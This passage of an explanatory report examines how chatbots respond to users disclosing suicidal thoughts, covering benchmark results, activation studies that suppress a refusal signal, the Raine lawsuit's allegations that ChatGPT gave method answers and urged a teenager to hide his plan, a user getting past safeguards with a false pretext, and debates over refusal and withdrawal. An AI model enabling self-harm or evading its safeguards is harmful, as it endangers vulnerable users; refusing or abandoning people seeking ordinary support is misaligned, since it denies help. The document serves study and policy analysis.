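| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
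| Offering steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best when they only had to avoid something. The last row matters least because the drafting model added a disclaimer criterion to every list by default.

The completeness of answers also hardly changed with the stage of the crisis. Average scores ranged from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

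### What the 35% figure means

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of these 36,337 conversations, or 35.3%, it missed at least one criterion for sources of help. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

Nix reported that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", but a model could miss a criterion by suggesting professional help in general when the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step, so the 35% figure doesn't mean that 35% of the answers lacked a crisis referral. In a random sample of 200 of the 12,824 conversations, 94.5% included some encouragement to contact a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person, though 18% had none in the final answer.

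These shares imply that models offered no route to human help at any point in about 2% of conversations where they recognised the crisis, and offered none in the final answer in about 6%. This assumes that every conversation outside the 35.3% did offer a route, which is likely because those answers met all the criteria for sources of help. Models therefore failed completely to direct someone to help much less often than the headline figure suggests, but they commonly gave incomplete or generic advice.

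Some of the omissions are debatable. In 25 of the sample's 120 multi-turn conversations, the model had suggested a source of help earlier but left it out of its final answer. Rein and colleagues count this as a failure because they score only that answer. A user who received a helpline number two messages earlier still has it, but may need to see it again if they are in more danger than before.

This test also counts recognition only if it shows in the answer. The guidelines did not specify whether a model had to name the distress or could just respond to it well. Clinicians agreed on only 75.1% of the recognition criteria, the lowest rate for any type. However, when clinicians did all the judging on the smaller sample, the rate of missed help after recognition was 38.0%, so the pattern did not come from using models as judges.

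Ten general-purpose models showed a similar contrast on another test, VERA-MH. According to Rein and colleagues, the models were strongest at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

### Omissions that models do not treat as mistakes

A model might leave out a source of help because it can't tell that its answer lacks one. Rein and colleagues tested this by showing 22 models their own incomplete answers beside a clinician's answer, without saying who wrote which. Each model chose the better message to send. In a separate question, the researchers quoted the criterion the model had missed and asked which answer met it.

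Models could usually identify the answer that met the criterion, but didn't usually judge it to be better. This pattern accounted for 85% of the missed criteria by weight, compared with only 4% for cases where the model couldn't tell the answers apart. When the missed criterion concerned sources of help, the models described leaving those sources out as right in 39% of their written explanations.

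Part of this preference was about style. Models preferred the alternative 10% of the time when a clinician had written it, but 34% of the time when another model had. Even when a model preferred the fuller answer and identified what its own answer lacked, its rewrite met the criterion it had originally missed only 53% of the time.

Better detection would probably not fix most of these omissions, because the models had already recognised the relevant content and still favoured a different kind of answer. Favouring those answers may sometimes be reasonable, since an answer that meets more criteria isn't always better for the user. Answers that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, not far above the 58.2% for answers they would not send. The clinicians also rarely agreed on which answers to send.

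Longer answers also have more chances to meet the criteria. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting for length moved it from first to seventh, although the adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. Meta also made the second- and third-ranked models, and it bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. A second panel of judges, which included no Meta model, ranked the top five in the same order.

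### A filter that blocked agitation more than suicide plans

Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final answer in 7.5% of its attempts. The empty answers tended to occur at the same points in the same conversations in every run, while the wording of its other answers varied. This suggests that a separate filter blocked the missing answers. Rein and colleagues couldn't determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and users of the Claude app may never encounter it.

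The filter blanked 34.2% of attempts on conversations the researchers classed as an escalation pattern, but only 0.8% of those on suicidal thoughts or on suicide planning. Rein and colleagues conclude that it reacted to agitation and hostility more than to danger. But across all subjects, 17.8% of attempts at the planning stage came back blank, compared with 2.4% at the earlier stage of contemplating harm. The filter therefore reacted to some kinds of planning, though rarely to suicide plans.

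Blocking and answer quality need separate scores, as a comparison of two versions of the model shows. Claude Fable 5.1 gave far fewer blank answers than the older version and scored slightly higher overall, at 71.6% against 69.4%. But on the conversations that both versions answered, the older one scored higher, at 74.9% against 72.6%, so the newer model's overall gain came from answering more often.

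### Telling a model about the risk

If failure to recognise risk were the main problem, telling a model about the risk should make its answers safer. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash and six open models. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, 1,500 social media posts from a self-harm dataset, and 243 posts from X that human annotators had labelled as self-harm.

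Each model answered each post under four conditions: with a risk label, with clinicians' instructions, with both, and with neither. For the Reddit posts, the labels came from a classifier and named themes such as loneliness, feeling like a burden or possible high suicide risk. For the other two sets, the label was a note that human annotators had flagged self-harm.

The instructions covered three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model had to express concern for the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give crisis contacts, encourage them to contact someone they trust and ask whether they were safe. At the middle level, it also had to ask gently about suicidal thoughts, but it could offer a simple coping step. At the lowest level, it gave ordinary support and did not raise suicide unless the post called for it.

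Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked each answer against 29 yes-or-no items in five groups:

| Group | Items | Examples of what counted as risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 4 | Missing signs of suicide risk, abuse or severe distress |
| Bias and stigma | 6 | Stigmatising people with suicidal thoughts, or showing bias about age, gender or culture |
| Inaccurate information | 7 | Giving wrong or outdated facts about health, coping or sources of help |
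| Uncritical affirmation | 5 | Agreeing with harmful beliefs or negative self-judgement |
| Overconfidence | 7 | Sounding too certain about a diagnosis or treatment, or ignoring a chatbot's limits |

An answer counted as risky if it failed any one of the 29 items, so a wrong web link counted as much as ignoring a clear sign of suicidal intent. None of the items assessed whether the answer gave information about self-harm methods.

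These are the shares of risky answers to the Reddit posts:

| Model | Neither | Label only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
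| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

On one set, the label alone significantly raised risk for Llama, Gemma, Phi and GPT-4o mini, and did not significantly lower it for any model. On the other two sets, the label alone significantly lowered risk in five of 16 comparisons and raised it in three. Across all three sets, the instructions alone significantly lowered risk in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the label and instructions together did so in all 24.

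### Why a label could make answers worse

On the Reddit posts, the four models that got worse did so mostly through inattention. GPT-4o mini's rate of inattention rose from 37.7% to 55.1% once it had the label. The label-only prompt may partly explain why the models overlooked distress more often after a warning about it. The prompt told them not to mention the labels explicitly, so a model that obeyed by avoiding the subject of suicide could be flagged for missing the risk.

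The prompt with instructions also told models not to mention their risk assessment, but it told them what to say about safety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. It does show that a warning without a clear rule for responding can backfire.

A model can respond to a warning by offering help that is wrong. When Gemma answered the posts from X, the label cut its rate of inattention from 11.9% to 6.2%, but the share of answers with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. After labelling, Goel and colleagues found inaccuracies that included irrelevant or unreliable sources of help and inappropriate advice to escalate.

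The instructions may be less effective for real people than the results suggest. Models were told to do many of the things that the grader checked for. At the crisis level, they were also told to write fewer than about 150 words and give no general advice, which left less room for factual errors. The large drop in risk shows that models can follow a clear protocol, but not that people in distress would find the answers helpful.

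Recognition still mattered when models had instructions. Without a label, the instructions told them to assess the suicide risk themselves and follow the steps for that level. On the posts from X, 16.5% of Gemini's answers were risky with the instructions alone, almost the same as the 16.9% without them. Adding the label reduced the figure to 2.1%. Gemini may have judged many of these posts to be low-risk and followed the instructions for ordinary support. A good protocol helps only if the model, or another part of the system, chooses the right risk level.

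### Refusing is not the same as handling distress

Without a label or instructions, Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of the posts, and Llama did so for 10% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never did. Refusal could not explain most of the risky answers, because several models that rarely refused still gave risky answers to around half of the Reddit posts.

The label also reduced refusals without making answers safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama's rate of refusing or avoiding engagement fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky answers rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

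To find out why, Goel and colleagues examined the activations of the six open models. In each, they used examples unrelated to suicide or self-harm to identify a signal that distinguishes ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. In Phi and Llama, this signal also predicted which disclosures the model would refuse. When they compared a disclosure Llama had explicitly refused with one it had answered, the signal was stronger for the refused one 88% to 93% of the time. For Phi, the figure was 73% to 90%.

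A person's description of their own distress can therefore trigger the same mechanism that makes a model refuse a dangerous request. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model mistakes the description for a dangerous request.

The researchers then suppressed the signal in both models, using sets of posts about half of which the model had originally refused. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the share of answers with a risk flag rose in five of six comparisons. On the Reddit posts, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama. The models answered more of the posts but did not get better at answering them, which suggests that refusal was not the main obstacle to a good answer.

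In a further test on Phi, Goel and colleagues kept the clinicians' instructions but restored the refusal signal that the instructions had weakened. Refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of answers had a risk flag, compared with 44.7% without the instructions. The instructions had therefore improved the answers' content as well as reducing refusals. Restoring the signal in Llama did not bring refusals back, so the evidence that these two effects are separate comes mainly from one small model.

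The refusal signal is not completely independent of how the models handle distress. Suppressing the signal also made both models less likely to name suicide or self-harm as a risk, on all three sets of posts. Part of this drop may be because the refusals had mentioned the risk, but refusing and handling distress may also share some of the same mechanism.

Goel and colleagues also traced which concepts were active in 20 inattentive answers from three even smaller models. Concepts related to suicide or danger were often present, but hedging, forum-style apologies or a standard supportive letter influenced the wording more. This exploratory result doesn't establish what caused the answers, but it suggests how a model could represent the risk and still give a generic answer.

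### Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

Work by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Goel and colleagues, found a similar separation for harmful requests, with language models encoding harmfulness separately from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) builds on that method and reports that in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, the internal signal for harm clearly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but has little in common with the signal for refusal. The similarity between the two signals is 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

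Such a model could detect that a request is harmful without refusing it, but the separation may vary between models. The same paper found that in OLMo-3, another open model, the harm signal overlapped moderately with signals for moral concepts, and that refusal drew on this overlap.

A signal that seems to represent harmfulness may also reflect simpler differences, such as vocabulary. For example, researchers can separate violent requests from questions about cooking by their words alone. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested easy comparisons like this one and harder ones on two open models, which process text in successive stages called layers. The signal was clearest in the early to middle layers for easy comparisons and much later for hard ones, which is consistent with the model needing more computation to represent meaning. On hard comparisons, signals found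 in English also worked less well in languages with less training data.

Self-harm may be another concept that forms late in a model's layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) found that signals for it formed consistently only in the last few layers, and that a signal taken from an early layer did not work in a late one. A researcher who looks at only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has no representation of self-harm. The study covered only small models.

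Most of this research concerns harmful requests, but someone who discloses suicidal thoughts may be asking only for support. Even a model that represented harmfulness perfectly would need to distinguish harmful requests from signs that the user is in danger, and many messages contain both.

### How far the findings apply to real chatbots

The evidence that current models can recognise risk and still answer incompletely is fairly strong, because DistressBench covers 25 models from ten developers, including recent commercial ones. The evidence about internal signals is much weaker. Goel and colleagues examined only open models, and they ran their causal tests on two small ones, chosen because they refused most often. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may work differently internally.

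The harmful effect of a label may also be smaller in stronger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest risk on the Reddit posts and hardly changed with the label. GPT-4o mini got worse, but it is an older model. A company that plans to pass its classifier's flags to a model should therefore test the effect using that model and the exact wording of the warning.

Goel and colleagues used single posts that people had written online for human readers. They didn't test conversations in which a user explains more after the first answer, or in which the disclosure came many messages earlier. GPT-5 nano graded everything, and the paper doesn't report how often its grades agreed with clinicians'. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a fall from around 50% to 3%, but they could affect the smaller differences.

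The study also tested disclosures, not requests for method information. Its argument against refusing to engage, which is also a clinical objection, doesn't apply to withholding dangerous details. Neither study reports how often a model that recognised the risk went on to give method information, which is the failure alleged in *Raine*. A warning might work better when a user asks for that information, since the model would have something specific to withhold, but neither study tested this.

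DistressBench scored only the text of the answer, so a missing helpline would matter less in an app that displays one in a banner beside the answer. But in the ChatGPT Health test, the banner often failed to appear.

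## Should every sign of risk lead to a block?

If a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still answer badly, a block on every message that shows signs of risk may seem the obvious remedy. But a block can mean several different things, and the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI supports more than one of them:

| Action | What the user still gets | The Raine family's position |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding dangerous detail | An answer to the rest of the message | ChatGPT should have fixed refusals for questions about methods, which users cannot get around |
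| Refusing the whole message | A short refusal, perhaps with a helpline | OpenAI should have kept an earlier rule of refusing |
| Ending the conversation | Nothing more in that chat | ChatGPT should do this automatically when methods come up |
| Alerting another person | Possibly a full answer as well | OpenAI should tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts |

The family's lawyers at Edelson PC don't describe the third demand consistently. In their final list, they ask for conversations to end when they turn to methods, but in an earlier passage they ask for an automatic end to conversations with "self-harm content", which could include a simple disclosure.

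### Withholding the detail or refusing the message

Withholding only the dangerous detail does the least damage when the system misjudges risk. A person in crisis still gets a response to their distress, and someone who was never at risk loses very little. However, the model has to identify the dangerous detail throughout the conversation, which is difficult when a request is indirect.

Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own test results as evidence that GPT-4o could not do this reliably. The model apparently scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a safeguard that fails in about a quarter of test conversations needs a backup.

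Refusing the whole message is a cruder rule, but it is easier to test and leaves less room for a partly harmful answer. Some clinicians favour something close to it. According to Edelson PC, a group of them published an open letter in September 2025 asking for ChatGPT to respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying at once that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs. They also wanted it to direct the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

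OpenAI disagrees. The February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the published guidelines for how its models should behave, lists a similar reply as an example of a bad answer. The preferred answer first responds to what the person said, then gives the same kind of referral.

### The comparison with copyright

The family argues that OpenAI already knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests, because ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted text, such as the full text of a book. Edelson PC also quotes OpenAI's statement in a separate copyright case that when its models detect certain risks, the system "won't provide an answer, even if it theoretically could". The firm says the contrast with how ChatGPT handled self-harm shows the company's priorities.

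The comparison with requests for a whole book works well for direct requests for information about self-harm methods. Both are usually recognisable from their wording, and OpenAI has decided that the model should not fulfil either. The comparison works less well for indirect requests. Refusing a person at risk may also make them feel abandoned, which is unlikely when ChatGPT refuses to provide a book.

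The comparison does not support ending conversations. Edelson PC says ChatGPT will "stop the conversation" over copyright, but the examples it quotes are refusals of single requests. One of them, about an image of a public figure, ends with an offer of other help.

### Did OpenAI's guidelines move from refusal to engagement?

The family also alleges that OpenAI replaced a rule of refusing with instructions to keep people talking, in order to increase use of ChatGPT. The published guidelines support only part of this:

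| Date | What the family alleges | What the guidelines contained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | An instruction to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Staying in the conversation became the main instruction | A firm rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, and a default not to "change or quit the conversation" |
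| February 2025 | OpenAI stopped prohibiting self-harm content and only urged caution | The same firm rule in a different section, and a default to "never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 wording, as Edelson PC reproduces it, is narrower than the family's reading. It covers requests for content, and someone who writes that they feel suicidal may not be requesting any. It also tells the model to refuse such requests but doesn't tell it to end the conversation. Fortune (2023) described the same guidelines as telling ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content.

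The instruction to stay in the conversation appeared in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), so the family is right that OpenAI's emphasis changed. But this instruction was a default that developers and users could change, while the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule they could not override. The *News Alert* summarising the complaint reverses this order by calling staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban secondary. Elsewhere in the complaint, the family says the guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

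It is also unclear how much the 2024 document influenced GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched five days later. OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the guidelines in that form, although parts came from documents it had used in training.

In February 2025, OpenAI published a list of disallowed content that did not mention self-harm. It had moved the self-harm ban to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", and Edelson PC infers that ChatGPT no longer had to refuse such requests. That inference is weak, because in the same section OpenAI instructs the model to refuse to help with crimes. The ban's wording did not change, and it still took priority over users' instructions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for self-harm methods, and the approved response is to provide none, refer the user to a crisis line and offer to keep listening.

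If ChatGPT gave Adam Raine the answers his parents allege, those answers broke OpenAI's published guidelines. Having guidelines doesn't clear the company, because a written ban doesn't protect users if the model still gives the banned answers.

The family has a better argument about the instructions' combined effect. OpenAI told its models to stay in the conversation and to assume good intentions. In the February 2025 section on illicit behaviour, it also told them never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A model trained on all three instructions could easily give an indirect request the benefit of the doubt.

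The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) now explicitly requires the same supportive, safety-focused response when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user never states an intention. It still prohibits the model from quitting the conversation.

As for motive, OpenAI said the February revision embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". In court, the company has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The family notes that his use rose sharply after the revision. But one person's use can rise for many reasons, and the model may not have changed on the date the guideline was published. Internal messages about the revision, and safety tests from before and after it, would be much better evidence.

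### What happens when a chatbot withdraws

Ending a conversation guarantees that the same chat can't produce a harmful answer later. This is valuable when safeguards weaken over time, or when a chatbot has begun to replace the people in someone's life. Edelson PC alleges that both happened to Adam, and that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

A person whose chat is blocked can still open a new one, where the system may have lost the earlier warning, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. They may also be alone when the conversation ends. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful.

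Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) studied a milder kind of withdrawal in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees in the US to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client sent seven messages, each introducing a new risk factor, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past stay in a psychiatric hospital.

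The participants checked 829 replies for five features of a good response, including an invitation to keep talking about the problem. Only 14% of the replies contained such an invitation, and invitations became rarer as the conversations went on. When a message mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh. These estimates are uncertain, but the decline was statistically significant.

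Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk but did less to keep the person talking. Its replies nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service.

The study did not test blocking, because a reply without an invitation still leaves the conversation open. It covered one model and five orderings of the risk factors. Since every message added a risk factor, Judd and colleagues could not separate the effect of rising risk from that of a longer conversation. They also didn't measure how withdrawal affects people who are actually at risk.

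Judd and colleagues' concern about those people comes from research on stigma and suicide prevention. People often confide in a chatbot because they expect privacy and no judgement. If it becomes distant after they disclose suicidal thoughts, they may feel rejected and be less willing to tell anyone else. Judd and colleagues also cite findings that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that treatments addressing suicide directly work better than those that avoid it.

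Most of this evidence comes from care given by people, so it doesn't prove that talking to a chatbot is protective, but it does undermine the assumption that refusing to talk is the safer choice. Ending the chat with a helpline number may not be enough. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a direct introduction to another provider worked better than an electronic referral.

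Companies have also answered this question differently. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy as of February 2026 was for Gemini to redirect people to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a message very probably concerned self-harm or suicide. They described OpenAI's approach as offering empathy, grounding exercises and directions to professional care.

### The cost to people who are writing, researching or grieving

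Because concerning messages are rare, a rule that blocked every sign of risk would mostly affect people who are not in danger, such as novelists, students of suicide prevention, or a grieving man who wants help with a eulogy for his sister.

These people lose almost nothing if the chatbot withholds method information, since a eulogy doesn't need it and a novel rarely does. Refusing the whole message denies them the help they came for. Ending the conversation may also cut them off from hours of work, and an alert could reveal to a relative something they had chosen to keep private. A refusal may hurt the bereaved man most, because it implies that nobody should discuss his sister's death. He may also need support.

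In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The law firm Edelson PC presents the post as evidence that OpenAI values engagement over safety. Even if the firm is right about the motive, the restrictions did make ChatGPT less useful to other users.

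A chatbot can't rely on a user's stated purpose to decide who is safe. Saltz and Leibowicz mention an essay by a writer who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by giving a false reason for asking. That is a good reason to withhold information about self-harm methods whatever purpose the user gives, but a much weaker reason to refuse to discuss fiction, research or grief. The chatbot can help with those topics without describing methods, and can respond if the user shows signs of distress.

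### Privacy or rescue?

Alerting another person can bring help to someone who will not seek it, and the case for an alert is strongest when the user has told nobody else. Edelson PC alleges that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden. An alert might have reached his parents while he was alive, without requiring him to make the call himself as a crisis referral would have.

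Clinicians may have to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. But they have training, a duty of care and legal limits on when to act, and they can question the patient, whereas a chatbot company may have only a transcript.

The main objection is that people may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide these thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Some of them might never confide in a chatbot that could call the police. Police visits can also be dangerous, especially for minority groups that face a higher risk of police violence.

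Even experts can't reliably predict suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Many of the others still need help, so contacting someone who cares about them may be worthwhile, but sending the police to all 100 would be much harder to justify.

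OpenAI decided in August 2025 not to refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police or connected users directly with human support. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents and nominated contacts, but it is less clear whether its position on the police has changed.

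A nominated contact avoids much of the privacy problem because the user agreed to the alert in advance. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate or who never set it up, probably including many who have told no one but the chatbot. The Raines demand mandatory reports to parents, which would reach more teenagers, but in some families a parent is part of the danger. Human reviewers could catch some of these cases and some false alarms, but strangers would then read very private conversations.

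A chatbot can also help users tell someone themselves. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could act like the "gatekeepers" in a common suicide prevention programme. Gatekeepers are members of the public trained to ask people about suicide, encourage them to accept help and refer them to it. This approach preserves the user's choice, but it may be too slow or too weak when the danger is immediate.

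### Where the sides agree

The Raines, OpenAI and the clinicians broadly agree that a chatbot should not tell someone at risk how to harm themselves. The family wants refusals that users can't get around, and OpenAI has banned its models from enabling self-harm since at least May 2024. Judd and colleagues consider it hazardous for a chatbot either to assist with suicide or to withdraw from the person. A chatbot can avoid both by giving a safe completion, in which it leaves out the method but still asks whether the person is safe and helps them contact someone.

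They disagree about whether a model can do this reliably throughout a conversation. The family has a strong case for ending conversations about methods if the model often gives in, but if it rarely does, cutting people off could cause more harm than it prevents.

After a person discloses a risk of self-harm, a company could also hold back every answer until a separate check finds no information about self-harm methods in it. Answers would be slower and the check would still miss some harmful ones, but the person could keep talking to the chatbot.

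## Which fixes have narrowed the gap, and by how much?

OpenAI's figures suggest that ChatGPT gives fewer harmful answers about self-harm than it did in mid-2025. The evidence that it now directs more people to help is weaker, and in an outside test of its version for teenagers, crisis referrals became less common.

### Retraining and routing in October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers. OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. This training addresses cases where a model recognises a crisis but still answers badly.

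OpenAI also began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a sign of distress can now change which model writes the answer.

OpenAI estimated that these changes made undesired answers 65% to 80% less common, with a 65% reduction for self-harm and suicide and an 80% reduction for emotional reliance on the chatbot. An answer counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so undesired answers might include kind replies with poor referrals as well as dangerous replies.

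OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds two narrower tests, which check only whether an answer contains disallowed content. The table gives the main before-and-after results for written conversations about self-harm, with the fall in failures calculated where OpenAI gave both scores:

| Test | Older model | Acceptable answers, before and after | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | August version of GPT-5 | Not given | 65% |
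| 630 hard cases, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | Not given | 52% |
| Over 1,000 hard conversations, graded automatically | August version of GPT-5 | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Hard prompts, self-harm intent | August version of GPT-5 | 87.4% to 93.3% | 47% |
| Hard prompts, self-harm instructions | August version of GPT-5 | 80.5% to 89.0% | 44% |

The last row, which is closest to what Adam Raine's parents allege, shows the smallest improvement, and the updated model still failed on 11% of the prompts. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts that its models handled badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

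That choice can also exaggerate progress. A test built from one model's mistakes is harder for that model than for its successor, which may make different mistakes that the test doesn't include. The live-traffic figure avoids this problem, but OpenAI can only count bad answers in conversations that its systems recognise as sensitive. If the systems miss a sensitive conversation, a bad answer in it may not appear in either the old rate or the new one.

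The clinicians' judgements are a useful check, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. None of the figures separates the effect of retraining from the effect of routing.

OpenAI also tested long conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions. It chose difficult ones based on real situations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The October model's safety also held up better as conversations grew longer. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the result is encouraging, but the company designed and graded the test itself.

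### Safety summaries

A better-trained model still can't take account of a warning that it never receives. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which carry a warning from one chat into another:

1. A conversation contains signs of a serious risk, such as suicidal intent.
2. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about those signs.
3. The system keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise answers.
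4. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT uses it when answering.
5. ChatGPT can then withhold dangerous details, try to calm the situation or direct the person to help.

The note can make ChatGPT more cautious about an indirect request in a new chat. But the fourth step is difficult because the system has to recognize that the note is relevant to a request that looks ordinary. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create notes and how long to use them.

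The same update included training to help ChatGPT connect warning signs within a single conversation. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe-response performance improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and without them the gains don't reveal how many failures remain. In this hypothetical example, the rate of safe answers rises by half each time:

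| Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Failures left in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 700 |
| 40% | 60% | 400 |
| 60% | 90% | 100 |

The gains limit how good the old results can have been. If OpenAI means that the rate of safe answers rose by half, the old rate was at most 67%, because a higher one would put the new rate above 100%. ChatGPT would then have failed in at least a third of the long test conversations before the update and, by the same reasoning, in at least 28% of the tests across conversations. The tests used hard cases, and a failure was any answer other than the intended safe one, whether or not it gave information about methods.

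The October update's 65% can't be compared directly with the May update's 50%, because the first is a fall in bad answers and the second is apparently a rise in good ones. The October update raised the rate of good answers from 77% to 91%, which is a 61% cut in failures but only an 18% rise in good answers.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false statement in a note could affect several later chats. A novelist whose research produced a mistaken note might get unduly cautious answers until the note expired. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, but an average over everyday chats is weak evidence about the few people with a mistaken note.

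### Self-harm scores in newer models

Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, compares seven models on the same set of difficult self-harm prompts. The tests exclude the filters around the model, and the score is the share of answers without disallowed content:

| Model | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 92.6% | 7.4% |
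| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.4% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.5 failed about six times as often as GPT-5.4, and the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol reversed less than half of that increase. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 models as similar to earlier ones in most categories, and some of the variation may be noise. Still, retraining a model for other reasons can undo part of an earlier safety gain, so a fix needs retesting with every release.

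OpenAI also tried to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would give disallowed answers in real use. It took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and graded the results automatically. Disallowed mental health answers fell from about 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02%. That category covers delusions, psychosis and mania, so this is not a self-harm rate. But outsiders need to know how often chatbots give harmful answers in real conversations, and this method gets closer to that than a set of hard prompts does.

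In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made significant gains in its tests of conversations where self-harm intent becomes clear only from context, both with and without safety context from other chats. OpenAI also built protections for under-18s into the model's training. In tests of how models treat teenagers, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, though the largest gains were in other areas, including eating disorders. Astra made these improvements while also being less likely to refuse harmless requests.

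Those results already describe an earlier version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

The GPT-5.6 models also came with a new kind of check. Classifiers read the internal activations of Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. This could keep users from reading an unsafe answer before its risk score arrives. However, OpenAI presents the check mainly as a defence against cyber and biological misuse, so it is not clear evidence of a fix for harmful answers about self-harm.

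### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's crisis banner and Google's one-touch helpline panel address the other part of the gap, the failure to direct someone to help after detecting risk. Both can appear even if the model's answer leaves out a helpline, but they don't remove method information from it.

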